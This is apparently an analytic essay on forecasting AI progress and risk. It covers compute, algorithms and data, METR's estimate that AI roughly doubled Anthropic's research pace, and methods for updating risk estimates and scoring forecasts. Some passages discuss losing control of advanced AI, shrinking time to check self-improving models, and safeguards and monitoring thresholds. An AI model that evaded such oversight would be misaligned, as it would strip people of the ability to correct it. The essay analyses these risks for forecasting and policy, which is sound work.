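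Training compute for a single model can also mislead forecasters. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, which was released six months earlier. For a model trained with half as much compute as GPT-4.5, the fixed-algorithm estimate would have predicted a 27% shorter time horizon, yet GPT-5 set records. OpenAI had found that it could gain more by adding reinforcement learning to a smaller model than by training a larger one. OpenAI's total research compute was still growing, so a forecaster who tracked the total would not have expected a decline.

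The different growth rates at Anthropic and OpenAI offer a test of how capability responds to compute. If both rates continue for two years, and each dollar buys the same amount of compute at both companies, the 0.89 multiplier implies that Anthropic's time horizon will grow 1.7 times as much as OpenAI's. That gap is only about 3.7 points on the ECI, so a difference in research quality could easily hide it. A developer could get a much clearer answer by training models of several sizes with the same modern methods, including reinforcement learning, and publishing the results.

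### Algorithms

Researchers usually estimate algorithmic progress as the part of capability growth that compute doesn't explain. The result therefore depends on the response to compute. On Ho and colleagues' scale, the best models improve by 0.55 units a year. If training compute grows fivefold a year, which is 0.70 powers of ten, then

algorithmic progress in powers of ten = (0.55 − 0.70 × r) / r

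where r is the gain from tenfold more compute. With the LLaMA 2 value of 0.46, algorithms become 3.1 times as efficient each year. With the LLaMA 3.1 value of 0.28, they become 18 times as efficient. The capability trend and the compute trend are the same in both calculations.

Published estimates range even more widely, from about threefold to 60-fold a year. Those near the bottom, such as the 2.8-fold estimate by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, are mostly based on how well a model predicts text. The highest comes from Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which measures the yearly fall in the training compute needed to match an earlier model's benchmark scores. Later developers can use better data, reinforcement learning and the outputs of stronger models to catch up. DistilBERT looks like a 33-fold gain by this measure, but its method required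 a trained BERT, so it would not have helped the first developer to reach that level.

Catch-up rates can help forecasters predict when a small company will be able to afford today's best capabilities. They shouldn't be used to predict progress at the frontier, because they include gains available only to developers behind it.

Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, investigated which inventions had produced an estimated 22,000-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency between 2012 and 2023. They removed modern improvements from small models and measured how much more compute the models then needed. These improvements accounted for less than a tenfold gain. Others described in the literature accounted for less than a further tenfold gain, which left most of the estimated gain unexplained.

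The missing gains came largely from scale. Gundlach and colleagues' comparison of Transformers with LSTMs, described earlier, implies that the Transformer's advantage grew roughly as compute to the power 0.42. Using extrapolations of this kind, they could explain a 6,930-fold gain, most of it from the move to Transformers.

If that power held at the frontier, fivefold more compute a year would raise the measured efficiency gain by a factor of 5^0.42, or about 2, without any new invention. If compute grew only 2.2-fold, the factor would be 1.4. Slower compute growth would then also slow measured algorithmic progress, even if researchers had as many ideas as before. But the extrapolation covers about ten orders of magnitude, so these factors are little more than illustrations.

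Whitfill and colleagues also expect a compute slowdown to slow algorithmic progress, but their reason is that developers would run fewer experiments. Experiments and scale can't both fully explain the same past gains, so a forecaster who estimated the effect of experiments from past trends and then added a separate scale effect would count some gains twice.

The two explanations differ in timing. The scale effect appears as soon as a developer trains a smaller model than planned, whereas a shortage of experiments takes effect over the following months and years. Researchers could distinguish them by training models with the methods of 2020, 2023 and 2026 at several sizes, using the same data. If the newer methods save the same proportion of compute at every size, scale is not the explanation. Until someone runs this test on recent methods, news of a better algorithm justifies only a small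 revision to a forecast, because the algorithm's value at the frontier is unknown before a developer uses it there.

### Data

The amount of data affects how much capability a developer gets from compute. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models and fitted this equation to their errors in predicting text:

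error = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28

N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model), and D is the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training text. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so a developer can use it for a larger model or for more text. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues then used similar compute to train Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. The equation gives an error of 1.993 for Gopher and 1.937 for Chinchilla, and Chinchilla beat Gopher on most tests.

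Earlier research had advised developers to put most additional compute into larger models. A forecaster who estimated before 2022 how capability responds to compute was partly measuring the effect of that mistaken advice.

The equation can also be used to estimate what happens when text runs out. A developer starting from Chinchilla with ten times the compute would normally increase both parameters and text by a factor of √10. If no more text is available and all the compute goes into parameters, the error falls by only 63% as much. A second tenfold increase brings 41% of the normal improvement. *Chinchilla Scaling: A replication attempt* (Besiroglu et al., 2024) refitted the equation and got different constants, which raise these figures to 85% and 58%. With either set of constants, the equation implies that a data shortage gradually weakens the response to compute, but the weakening is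 slower with the refitted ones.

Villalobos and colleagues have forecast when developers will reach this limit. The 2022 version of *Will we run out of data?* projected that high-quality text would run out before 2026. The 2024 version estimated the usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens and projected that developers would use it all between 2026 and 2032. The date moved later partly because new evidence showed that developers could use more of the existing text, since filtered web pages worked as well as carefully selected sources and models could learn from the same text several times.

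AI-written text can extend the supply of training text further. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang and colleagues (2025) trained models on a mix of one-third web text rephrased by a model and two-thirds ordinary web text. With large amounts of data, these models reached the same error 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on ordinary text alone. Training only on rephrased text brought no such speed-up. Rephrasing could help developers who are short of good text, but it doesn't add new facts about the world.

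Reinforcement learning needs tasks with answers that a computer can check, so running out of text doesn't limit it directly. It has limits of its own. Khatri and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, found that success rates followed an S-shaped curve as compute increased:

share of the possible gain = 1 / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

Here C_mid is the compute that achieves half the possible gain, and B is the steepness of the curve. If B is 1, a tenfold increase in compute from C_mid raises the share of the possible gain achieved from 50% to 91%, but the next tenfold increase adds only 8 points. Better methods or harder tasks can raise the ceiling. The gain from more reinforcement learning compute therefore depends on how quickly developers can produce new tasks, which outsiders can rarely observe.

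The most recent evidence comes from METR researchers, who examined Anthropic's internal data in the autumn of 2026 and saw no sign that a shortage of training data would hold back progress during the following year. They were not confident, because their view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times as they learned more. Zvi also notes that Anthropic redacted the supporting analysis. A forecaster might reasonably postpone the expected effect of a data shortage by a year or so, but has little reason to rule it out for 2030. A developer could settle the matter by reporting how much its models improve when it increases compute on the same texts and tasks, and how much more they improve when it adds new ones.

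### METR's investigation of Anthropic

In its November report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR tried to measure how much AI was contributing to AI research. METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff to work at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They also saw records of algorithmic efficiency and spending on AI agents, though Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

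METR used scores on AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI, to estimate a 1.9-fold acceleration. After considering all the evidence, its researchers said they would not be surprised if the true figure was as low as 1.3 or as high as 3.

The estimate depends heavily on models that outsiders can't test. Infobae reports that Anthropic had earlier published a figure of 1.7 and that METR's figure was higher because it included unreleased models. Three recent ones finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. From the public models alone, someone could still argue that Claude Mythos was a single jump and that progress otherwise continued at its old pace.

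METR's estimate also depends on the method of analysis and the models included. It ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 across methods, and fell to 1.4 when it included models from all developers. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's older scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later acceleration, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models, which would make the wider comparison misleading.

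If METR is right that training compute did not start growing faster, a change in compute growth can't explain the acceleration, but compute could still account for much of the underlying progress. METR described the 80% share it attributed to AI as a guess. Applying that share to METR's wider range of 1.3 to 3 suggests that AI was making progress 1.24 to 2.6 times as fast. Uncertainty about the 80% widens that range further.

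AI's share also seems to have grown during the year. METR thinks causes other than AI played a large role in late 2025. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes a statement Anthropic made in the spring of 2026, which said the company could confidently attribute the identifiable gains in Claude Mythos to human research. Its staff had done that research without much help from the AI of the time, according to the statement. If AI's share did grow, an average over the whole year understates its contribution in October.

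METR had warned that its estimate might be too high, but also gave reasons it might be too low. Some growth rates had risen again recently, and AECI had sometimes grown more slowly than the models' practical effects. But in its November test, Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own work, and none of them, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard it expects of employees. This result supports the concern that benchmarks exaggerate the improvement.

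Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning in METR's report because of Anthropic's redactions. The report ran to about 100 pages before the cuts. METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether METR's conclusions depended on that material. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check. He argued in a statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), that publishing the causes of the speed-up would worsen the risks that worried METR.

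Mother Jones reports that critics also question METR's independence, because it needs the company's permission for such work. METR's funding comes from donations, and its findings were not especially convenient for a company about to go public. Even so, a conclusion that outsiders can't reproduce justifies a smaller forecast revision than the same conclusion published with its data. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR's researchers disagreed about some of the evidence.

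### Anthropic's own assessment

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI doubling the pace of progress. In its August risk report, the company said leading indicators showed an acceleration of less than twofold. It also said AI had been key to keeping progress fast, although other factors had probably caused the original speed-up in 2025.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold in July. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), the reviewers calculated a 1.97-fold acceleration from figures in the private version. Most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, still leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed the threshold by then.

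On 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. Zinner points out that the company based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. A day earlier, the company had said its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain about this. The two statements are compatible because the earlier one was about a single model and the later one was about a trend.

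Anthropic was updating its forecasts on news about inputs before the results were complete. It had good reason to, because benchmark scores reflect research done months earlier. Anthropic also has internal forecasts that outsiders can't see. The announcement is evidence that those forecasts point towards acceleration, but it doesn't give the acceleration's size or date. McCandlish had promised a fuller company analysis of the pace of progress within weeks of METR's report.

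### How much research labour a doubling requires

If AI doubles the overall pace of progress, it must speed up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra explains this by working backwards from the result. Researchers' work improves algorithms but doesn't directly increase training compute. With compute growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve more than twice as fast for total progress to double. Using the growth rates of 3.6-fold for compute and 3.0-fold for algorithms from earlier, the required speed-up in algorithms is

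(2 × 1.03 − 0.56) / 0.48 ≈ 3.1

Cotra uses a rounder range of 2 to 3 for the speed-up in algorithms. Improving algorithms requires experiments as well as labour, so faster researchers alone don't speed it up in proportion. If experimental compute and labour are equally important, doubling labour multiplies the pace by only √2, so a 2- to 3-fold speed-up in algorithms requires about a 4- to 9-fold speed-up in labour. New ideas also get harder to find, so sustaining the faster pace takes ever more labour. Cotra roughly estimates that researchers at Anthropic are now working about ten times as fast.

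The twelvefold figure from employees' informal polls is similar to Cotra's answer, and is double what they had reported a few months before. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because Cotra's answer depends strongly on how important labour is assumed to be. METR (2026) had also criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and question framing, and noted that people struggle to judge how much AI speeds them up.

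The equation in Whitfill and colleagues' appendix implies an even larger requirement. With compute growing fivefold a year and staff 1.6-fold, permanently doubling the horizon's growth rate would require effective research labour to grow about 70-fold a year. A one-time tenfold gain in labour would produce only a temporary acceleration. If METR's estimate is right, either much of the current speed-up will fade, or labour matters more than Whitfill and colleagues assume.

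Evidence from OpenAI points to a smaller effect. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, the company asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their AI coding agents for three months. The median answers were 30% of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. Suppose research output is proportional to E^(1−α) × L^α, as in the appendix, and that agents multiply it by m. The answers then imply

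m × 0.7^(1−α) = 1 and m × 0.6^α = 1

The solution is α = 0.41 and m = 1.23, so agents would raise research output by about 23%. That is far below Cotra's estimate for Anthropic, even after allowing for the importance of compute, since a tenfold speed-up in labour with this α would raise output 2.6-fold. Part of the gap may reflect a real difference between the companies. The question also covered only three months, and researchers may find it hard to imagine losing staff or tools.

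According to OpenAI's other figures, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 35% of those that involved launching them and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. Their overall success rate on research tasks of two to four hours doubled from 23% to 46% between March and October. If the tasks that still need people delay the rest of a project, speeding up the others will have a limited effect until agents succeed more often at the hardest ones.

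AI assistance with research also uses compute. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. The heaviest-using tenth of researchers each used at least $23,000 worth a day. A chip shortage would therefore reduce the supply of AI assistance as well as the size of training runs and the number of experiments. A forecaster who treats AI assistance as independent of compute will underestimate the effect of a shortage.

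The best test would be for a developer to give its newest models to randomly chosen research teams a few months before the other teams, then compare how much the two groups improve training efficiency with the same compute. It is easier to measure how fast individuals complete set tasks, but that doesn't show whether the whole company makes progress faster. Without such an experiment, developers could publish yearly figures for algorithmic efficiency, staff, experimental compute and spending on agents. METR saw much of this information at Anthropic but could not publish it.

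### Why past responses may not last

In *Econometric Policy Evaluation: A Critique* (1976), the economist Robert Lucas gave a general reason to distrust coefficients fitted to past data. He argued that the relations in economic models partly reflect people's decisions, and that people decide differently when policy changes. For example, unemployment had tended to be lower when inflation was high. A government that deliberately kept inflation high could not rely on this relation, because workers and companies would come to expect the inflation and set wages and prices accordingly.

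AI developers can also respond to slower compute growth by changing how they divide their compute. Whitfill and colleagues assume that training and experimental compute grow at the same rate, which is reasonable while total compute grows steadily. Suppose a developer uses 20% of its compute for training and the rest for experiments, and growth in the total then slows from fivefold a year to 2.2-fold. The developer could keep training compute growing fivefold by raising its share to 45% after one year and 100% after two, which would leave none for experiments. New models would seem almost unaffected at first, so someone who estimated the effect of the slowdown from the first year's scores would conclude that compute hardly mattered.

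Developers could also adapt to a slowdown in ways that reduce its effect on capability. A company with plenty of chips has little reason to spend months making its training code 20% more efficient, but that work would be worth much more if chips became scarce. Coefficients estimated from the years of rapid growth don't include this response, so they may overstate how much a lasting shortage would slow progress.

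Lucas's remedy was to model the decisions themselves. For AI, that means estimating how much a model gains from compute under a fixed training method separately from how developers choose to divide their compute. The first is closer to a technical fact, though it also changed with Chinchilla and with reasoning models. The second depends on budgets, competition and law, so a forecaster should reconsider it whenever those change.

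The critique doesn't show how large such changes are. In *The Lucas Critique in Practice*, Ericsson and Irons (1995) reviewed the economic research and found very little evidence that the critique had mattered in real models. After a change, it is better to keep each old coefficient as the central estimate, because discarding them all would leave a forecaster with nothing to calculate from. The range around each estimate should widen in proportion to how far conditions have moved from the period it came from, then narrow as results arrive. For AI-assisted research the range should be especially wide, because the early data come from tools that helped people write code, and forecasters now need to estimate the effect of systems that may choose and run the experiments.

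## Revising risk estimates when the capability forecast changes

Many people follow capability forecasts because they need to estimate a risk, such as the chance that someone uses AI to start an epidemic. An earlier capability date doesn't raise every such risk in proportion, because harm also depends on safeguards, on people's intentions and on practical obstacles that AI doesn't remove. To separate these influences, a forecaster can divide the possible states of AI into levels and write the risk for a given year as

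risk = Σ P(level) × P(harm | level)

Here P(level) is the chance that AI is at that level during the year, P(harm | level) is the chance of harm if it is, and Σ adds the products for all levels. If the yearly risks are small, their sum is close to the risk over the whole period. A new capability forecast changes P(level), but the forecaster still has to decide whether P(harm | level) changes too.

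### When capability arrives two years sooner

Suppose a forecaster expects a dangerous capability at the start of 2032 and effective safeguards a year later. The yearly chance of a disaster is 0.1% without the capability, 2% with the capability but no safeguards, and 0.4% with both. New evidence then moves the capability to the start of 2030. For the ten years from 2027 to 2036, the risk is:

| | Years without the capability | Years with no safeguards | Years with safeguards | Total risk |
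|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old forecast | 5 | 1 | 4 | 4.1% |
| New forecast, safeguards still due in 2033 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 7.9% |
| New forecast, safeguards also two years earlier | 3 | 1 | 6 | 4.7% |

The same revision nearly doubles the risk if the safeguards have a fixed date, but raises it by only about 15% if they keep pace with the capability. If the safeguards had been due in 2029, before the capability arrives under either forecast, the risk would have risen from 2.5% to 3.1%.

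The change in risk also depends on the period the estimate covers. Suppose developers have a 10% chance of losing control of the first AI system that passes some capability level, whenever that happens. Expecting that system earlier then raises the estimated chance of disaster by 2030, but not the chance that it ever happens. Faster progress could also raise the 10%. Rodriguez points out that when each AI model helps to build the next one sooner, developers have less time to check that the new model is safe. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects the idea that AI carries a fixed probability of disaster, because the danger depends on how developers train, test and restrict their models.

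Some safeguards have calendar deadlines. In February 2026 Anthropic set a deadline of 1 January 2027 for developing an internal method of finding ways around its chemical and biological weapons safeguards. The method had to do at least as well as all the participants in the company's reward programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* gives the completion date as 6 October, almost three months early. Those three months would offset only a small part of a revision like Kokotajlo's. Between December 2025 and August 2026, he brought his forecast date for the Automated Coder forward by more than two years.

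Risk estimates can also change when the capability forecast doesn't. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic raised its risk rating for known kinds of chemical and biological weapons after disclosing that its classifiers, which screen for dangerous use, had a gap that the company didn't notice for eleven months. A forecaster who assumed the safeguards were working would have underestimated P(harm | level) throughout that time.

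### Biological risk after an early surprise

Forecasters can state in advance how a capability would change their risk estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* collected such conditional forecasts from 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. They estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people, then re-estimated it under 13 scenarios of AI capability.

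The median expert put the risk at 0.3%. The median estimate rose to 1.5% in a scenario where AI, evaluated in early 2026, matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks how to fix laboratory experiments that have gone wrong.

If p is the chance that AI would match the virologists by then, a consistent forecaster's estimates have to satisfy

0.3% = p × 1.5% + (1 − p) × (risk if AI doesn't match them)

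The last term can't be negative, so someone who gave both median answers could have put p at 20% at most. Most participants did expect the match to come after 2030, but the Institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that OpenAI's o3 model had already reached that level by April 2025.

Taken literally, the median answers now imply a fivefold increase in the risk estimate. Safeguards could cancel much of that increase. In another scenario, AI enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus, and the median expert put the risk at 1.25%. That estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies prevented users from bypassing their models' restrictions and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. These measures removed about nine-tenths of the increase over the baseline. If they worked equally well in the virology scenario, the risk would be about 0.4%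 instead of 1.5%. A forecaster revising the estimate today has to judge how much of this protection is in place.

The next survey showed no sign of a fivefold revision. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues questioned 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists some months after o3's result. The median estimate of the risk for 2028 was again 0.3%, even though the question now also covered outbreaks that caused $1 trillion of damage. This was a different sample, so it can't show whether the original experts changed their minds. Individual estimates also varied by much more than a factor of five. A quarter of the forecasters gave 0.005% or less, and a quarter gave 1% or more.

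Parry and colleagues studied a randomized trial of whether AI helps novices in a real laboratory. The non-profit Active Site gave 153 people eight weeks to complete three core tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Of those with access to AI models from mid-2025, 5.2% succeeded, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The median forecaster had expected 27% to succeed with AI and 12% with only the internet.

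Once they knew the result, 26 of the 65 forecasters who answered again lowered their estimate of outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They also said how they would respond if a repeat of the trial with newer models had various results:

| Novices who succeed with AI | Median risk of an outbreak in 2028 |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.3% |
| 25% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 1.3% |

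Based on these answers, lowering the expected success rate from about 25% to 5% should cut the risk by more than half, but the forecasters cut it by a third. This is weak evidence that they underreacted, because the table is about newer models and the medians may come from different people.

A forecaster can also use the table to calculate how a capability revision changes the risk. Suppose they assign probabilities of 80%, 15% and 5% to the three success rates, which gives a risk of 0.41%. If new models change those probabilities to 50%, 30% and 20%, the risk rises to 0.62%. This is an increase of about half, even though the probability of the highest success rate has quadrupled.

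o3's test score and the laboratory trial justify a smaller increase in the risk estimate than the original study implied. The score showed that AI had reached the specified level of knowledge early, but the trial suggested that this knowledge helped novices less than forecasters had thought. The trial tested only novices and models from mid-2025, so it doesn't rule out a larger effect from newer models or among people with laboratory training.

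### Faster AI research and its consequences

The Institute also worked with METR on a pilot survey about the effects of AI doing AI research. The participants were eight people with experience in AI research or AI forecasting and ten superforecasters (METR, 2025). They estimated the chance that, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow by as large a factor as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. That would mean two years of progress at three times the earlier rate.

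| Median chance of threefold acceleration | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Without any condition | 20% | 8% |
| If AI outperforms people on month-long, open-ended research projects | 20.5% | 18% |

The condition removed most of the disagreement. Both groups thought they would learn little from AI beating people at day-long research tasks, because many participants already expected it by 2027. The sample was tiny, and answers to several questions differed by several orders of magnitude.

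AI probably can't yet complete month-long projects. Greenblatt's AI systems fell well short of this on a difficult research task in early 2026. According to ETV Bharat, METR reported in November that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people. But METR also found that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled, mostly because of AI. A forecaster who was waiting for AI to complete month-long projects before expecting faster research would have revised their risk estimates too late.

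Whether the survey's threefold acceleration is close depends on the baseline. METR compared Anthropic's recent pace with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, but the ECI's growth rate had already risen 1.87-fold in the spring of 2024. A further 1.9-fold increase at Anthropic would make its pace about 3.5 times the pace before that rise. This comparison is crude because it covers one company over one year, and benchmark points aren't the same as effective compute. The survey also required the acceleration to last two years.

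News about the pace of research does little to resolve the disagreement about harm. The survey asked about four extreme events, including a halving or doubling of world energy use within a year and a disaster on the scale of COVID. The experts' medians were all above 18%, and the superforecasters' were all below 0.5%. Both groups gave much higher estimates, by similar proportions, when they assumed a threefold acceleration. If both groups doubled their estimates, 18% would become 36% and 0.4% would become 0.8%.

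The written explanations suggest why. Experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived, and expected AGI to transform energy use. Superforecasters disagreed among themselves about whether it meant AGI, and doubted that AGI would have such effects, because of physical limits and human intervention. The main disagreement is therefore about P(harm | level), which more benchmark scores won't settle. Observing how quickly companies turn AI advances into factories and power plants, and how well governments contain early accidents, would help more.

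Several prominent forecasters of AI risk became more alarmed after METR's November report. Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, saw "a reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that would kill very many people or overthrow the government. Mother Jones calls that timescale an outlier even among people who worry about such risks, most of whom think in years. Christiano didn't give separate figures for AI's capability and for harm given that capability, so readers can't tell which of the two he revised. Zvi gave a forecast for a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 and a separate judgement that humanity could realistically lose control that year but probably wouldn't.

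### Thresholds, safety margins and review dates

Developers can't reconsider every safeguard each time a forecast changes, so some set thresholds in advance, which are levels of capability or rates of progress at which they commit to particular measures. For example, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be closely monitoring its own AI development by the time AI doubles the pace of its research.

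According to Cotra, Anthropic's safety policy of July 2026 sets two conditions for this threshold. The company must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research. The increase must also be plausibly due to AI doing the research rather than to faster growth in compute or other inputs. Because expected progress counts, a revised forecast can trigger the threshold before any benchmark score does.

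A threshold needs a safety margin, because safeguards take time to build:

margin = pace of progress × time needed to prepare

If preparation takes six months and Anthropic's models gain 15.5 points a year on its capability index, the threshold has to be about 8 points below the dangerous level. At 1.9 times that pace, the margin has to be nearly 15 points. A company that kept the old margin would have a little over three months to prepare. Reviews should also be closer together for the same reason. Anthropic published risk reports in February and August 2026, and at the faster pace its models could gain as much in six months as they used to in almost a year.

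Developers can also slow the use of new models so that safeguards have time to catch up. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that Anthropic has put off training its next model and may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. Anthropic is also trying a 14-day wait before it uses each model that advances its capabilities to help improve future ones. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days for much more capable models.

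Anthropic has recently finished training a new internal model roughly every six weeks. At that rate, if researchers had to wait 60 to 90 days before using each new model, they would always work with one at least a generation old. A 14-day wait would take up about a third of each model's time as the newest available. Researchers could still use its predecessor during the wait, so the effect on the overall pace would be smaller.

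Outsiders can't check whether such delays happen. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date, and that the company alone decides when its preparations are sufficient. Anthropic's October prospectus had already mentioned a delay of more than a month, so METR's November report can't have caused the original decision to delay. Tech Trenches still accepts that Anthropic moved something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

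### Had Anthropic crossed its threshold?

The dispute over Anthropic's threshold began because METR found the company's evidence too weak. In its May 2026 review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but said the report didn't establish this. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR based its own conclusion on its tests of the model and on the absence of public reports that the model had automated any major field.

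METR also criticised the February report for overlooking the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could fully automate it. Six months later, METR described much the same situation at Anthropic. A developer that watches only for full automation can correctly report that it hasn't happened, even though faster research is already reducing the time left to build safeguards.

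In August, Anthropic judged that it had not reached the threshold. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* kept the risk rating for automated research at "low", though with less confidence than in February. METR later agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, but thought they might already have crossed the threshold. Risk can be low even after the threshold is crossed because Anthropic intends it as an early warning. Crossing it leaves less time to prepare, even if current models are still too weak to cause a catastrophe.

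Cotra concluded from METR's findings that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by early November. Zinner notes that Anthropic said in its prospectus at the time only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. A few days later the company announced that it had met the threshold, but it based this on the progress it expected, whereas Cotra had relied on the acceleration METR had already measured.

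Three choices affect whether the measured acceleration was enough:

- **The starting point.** In the spring, Anthropic calculated a 1.86-fold increase if the faster trend began with Claude Opus 4.5 and a 4.28-fold increase if it began with Claude Opus 4.6, as *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports. The second figure rests on very little data after the break.
- **The contribution of AI.** The part of the speed-up that METR attributes to AI, about 1.7-fold, falls short if AI alone has to double the pace. On Cotra's reading, overall progress has to double and AI has to be a plausible cause.
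- **The required certainty.** METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 implies roughly a 40% chance that the true acceleration was above twofold, assuming errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale.

Even a small chance that a developer has crossed a threshold can justify acting. Suppose that strengthening security a few months too early costs $50 million, while doing so too late causes $1 billion of expected harm. Acting early is then worthwhile once the chance of having crossed the threshold exceeds 5%. On these numbers, Anthropic should have acted well before November, even if its August reading was more likely to be correct.

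### Testing whether risk estimates keep up

A decade without a disaster is weak evidence about whether forecasters have revised their risk estimates enough. The chance of ten years passing without a major human-caused epidemic would be 97% if the yearly risk were 0.3%, and still 86% if it were 1.5%.

A more practical test is whether forecasters follow their own conditional answers. The same people would have to state how a specific, measurable result would change their estimate, answer again soon after it occurred, and report any change in safeguards they had taken into account. Parry and colleagues came close to this design. Their forecasters expected 7% of novices with AI to succeed if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. If a repeat found 25% succeeding, the same panel should raise its median risk estimate from 0.2% to about 0.7%. If the median stayed at 0.2%, the forecasters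 would have to explain what they now believed about safeguards or about the path from laboratory skill to an outbreak.

For AI research, the most useful evidence would be a record of the dates when each developer's models reached a threshold and when the corresponding safeguards began to work. Outside evaluators could keep that record without revealing how the models were trained. Anthropic has said it is giving six METR staff access similar to its employees', so METR may be able to keep one there. If the time without adequate safeguards grew from one threshold to the next while the company still rated the risk "low", the company would have to explain why the risk had not risen.

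## Measuring forecast skill after conditions change

Forecasters of AI capability get feedback sooner than forecasters of disasters, because many capability questions resolve within a year or two. But forecasters who did well before conditions changed may not do well afterwards, and if their results are compared carelessly, the change alone can make them look skilful.

### Scores for events, categories and quantities

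For an event that either happens or doesn't, the usual measure is

Brier score = (f − o)²

Here f is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. The tournament that Atanasov and colleagues studied used a version that doubles these scores. If the true chance is p, the expected score is p(1 − p) + (f − p)². The forecaster can't reduce the first term, and the second is zero only if f equals p, so exaggerating or hedging makes the expected score worse.

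For ordered categories, the ranked probability score adds up squared errors in cumulative probabilities:

ranked probability score = Σ(F_k − O_k)²

F_k is the forecast probability of category k or any lower one, and O_k is 1 if the outcome was in one of those categories and 0 otherwise. The 2026 hurricane season was below normal, so NOAA's August forecast of 75% below normal, 20% near normal and 5% above normal scores (0.75 − 1)² + (0.95 − 1)², or 0.065. The May forecast scores 0.21. NOAA's August 2018 forecast gave 60% to below normal and 30% to near normal, but the season was above normal, so it scores 0.6² + 0.9², or 1.17. If that season had been near normal, the score would have been only 0.37, because near normal is closer to the category the forecast favored.

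The continuous version replaces the sum over categories with an integral over all values of a quantity:

continuous ranked probability score = ∫(F(x) − O(x))² dx

F(x) is the forecast probability that the result will be x or less, and O(x) is 1 if the result was x or less and 0 otherwise. Suppose someone's forecast for ECI is a bell curve centered on 168 with a standard deviation of 3 points. The score is 0.7 points if the result is 168 and 1.8 if it is 171. A forecaster who states 168 with complete certainty scores 0 in the first case and 3 in the second.

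Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often events happen:

calibration error = Σ(n_k/N)(f_k − o_k)²

The forecaster's N forecasts fall into groups with the same stated probability f_k. Group k has n_k forecasts, and o_k is the share of its events that happened. If the forecaster gives 20 events a 70% chance and 12 of them happen, the group's squared calibration error is (0.7 − 0.6)², or 0.01. Good calibration isn't enough, because someone who says 30% every time is perfectly calibrated if 30% of all events happen, but doesn't distinguish likely events from unlikely ones.

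A skill score compares a forecaster's error with that of a simple reference forecast:

skill = 1 − forecaster's score / reference score

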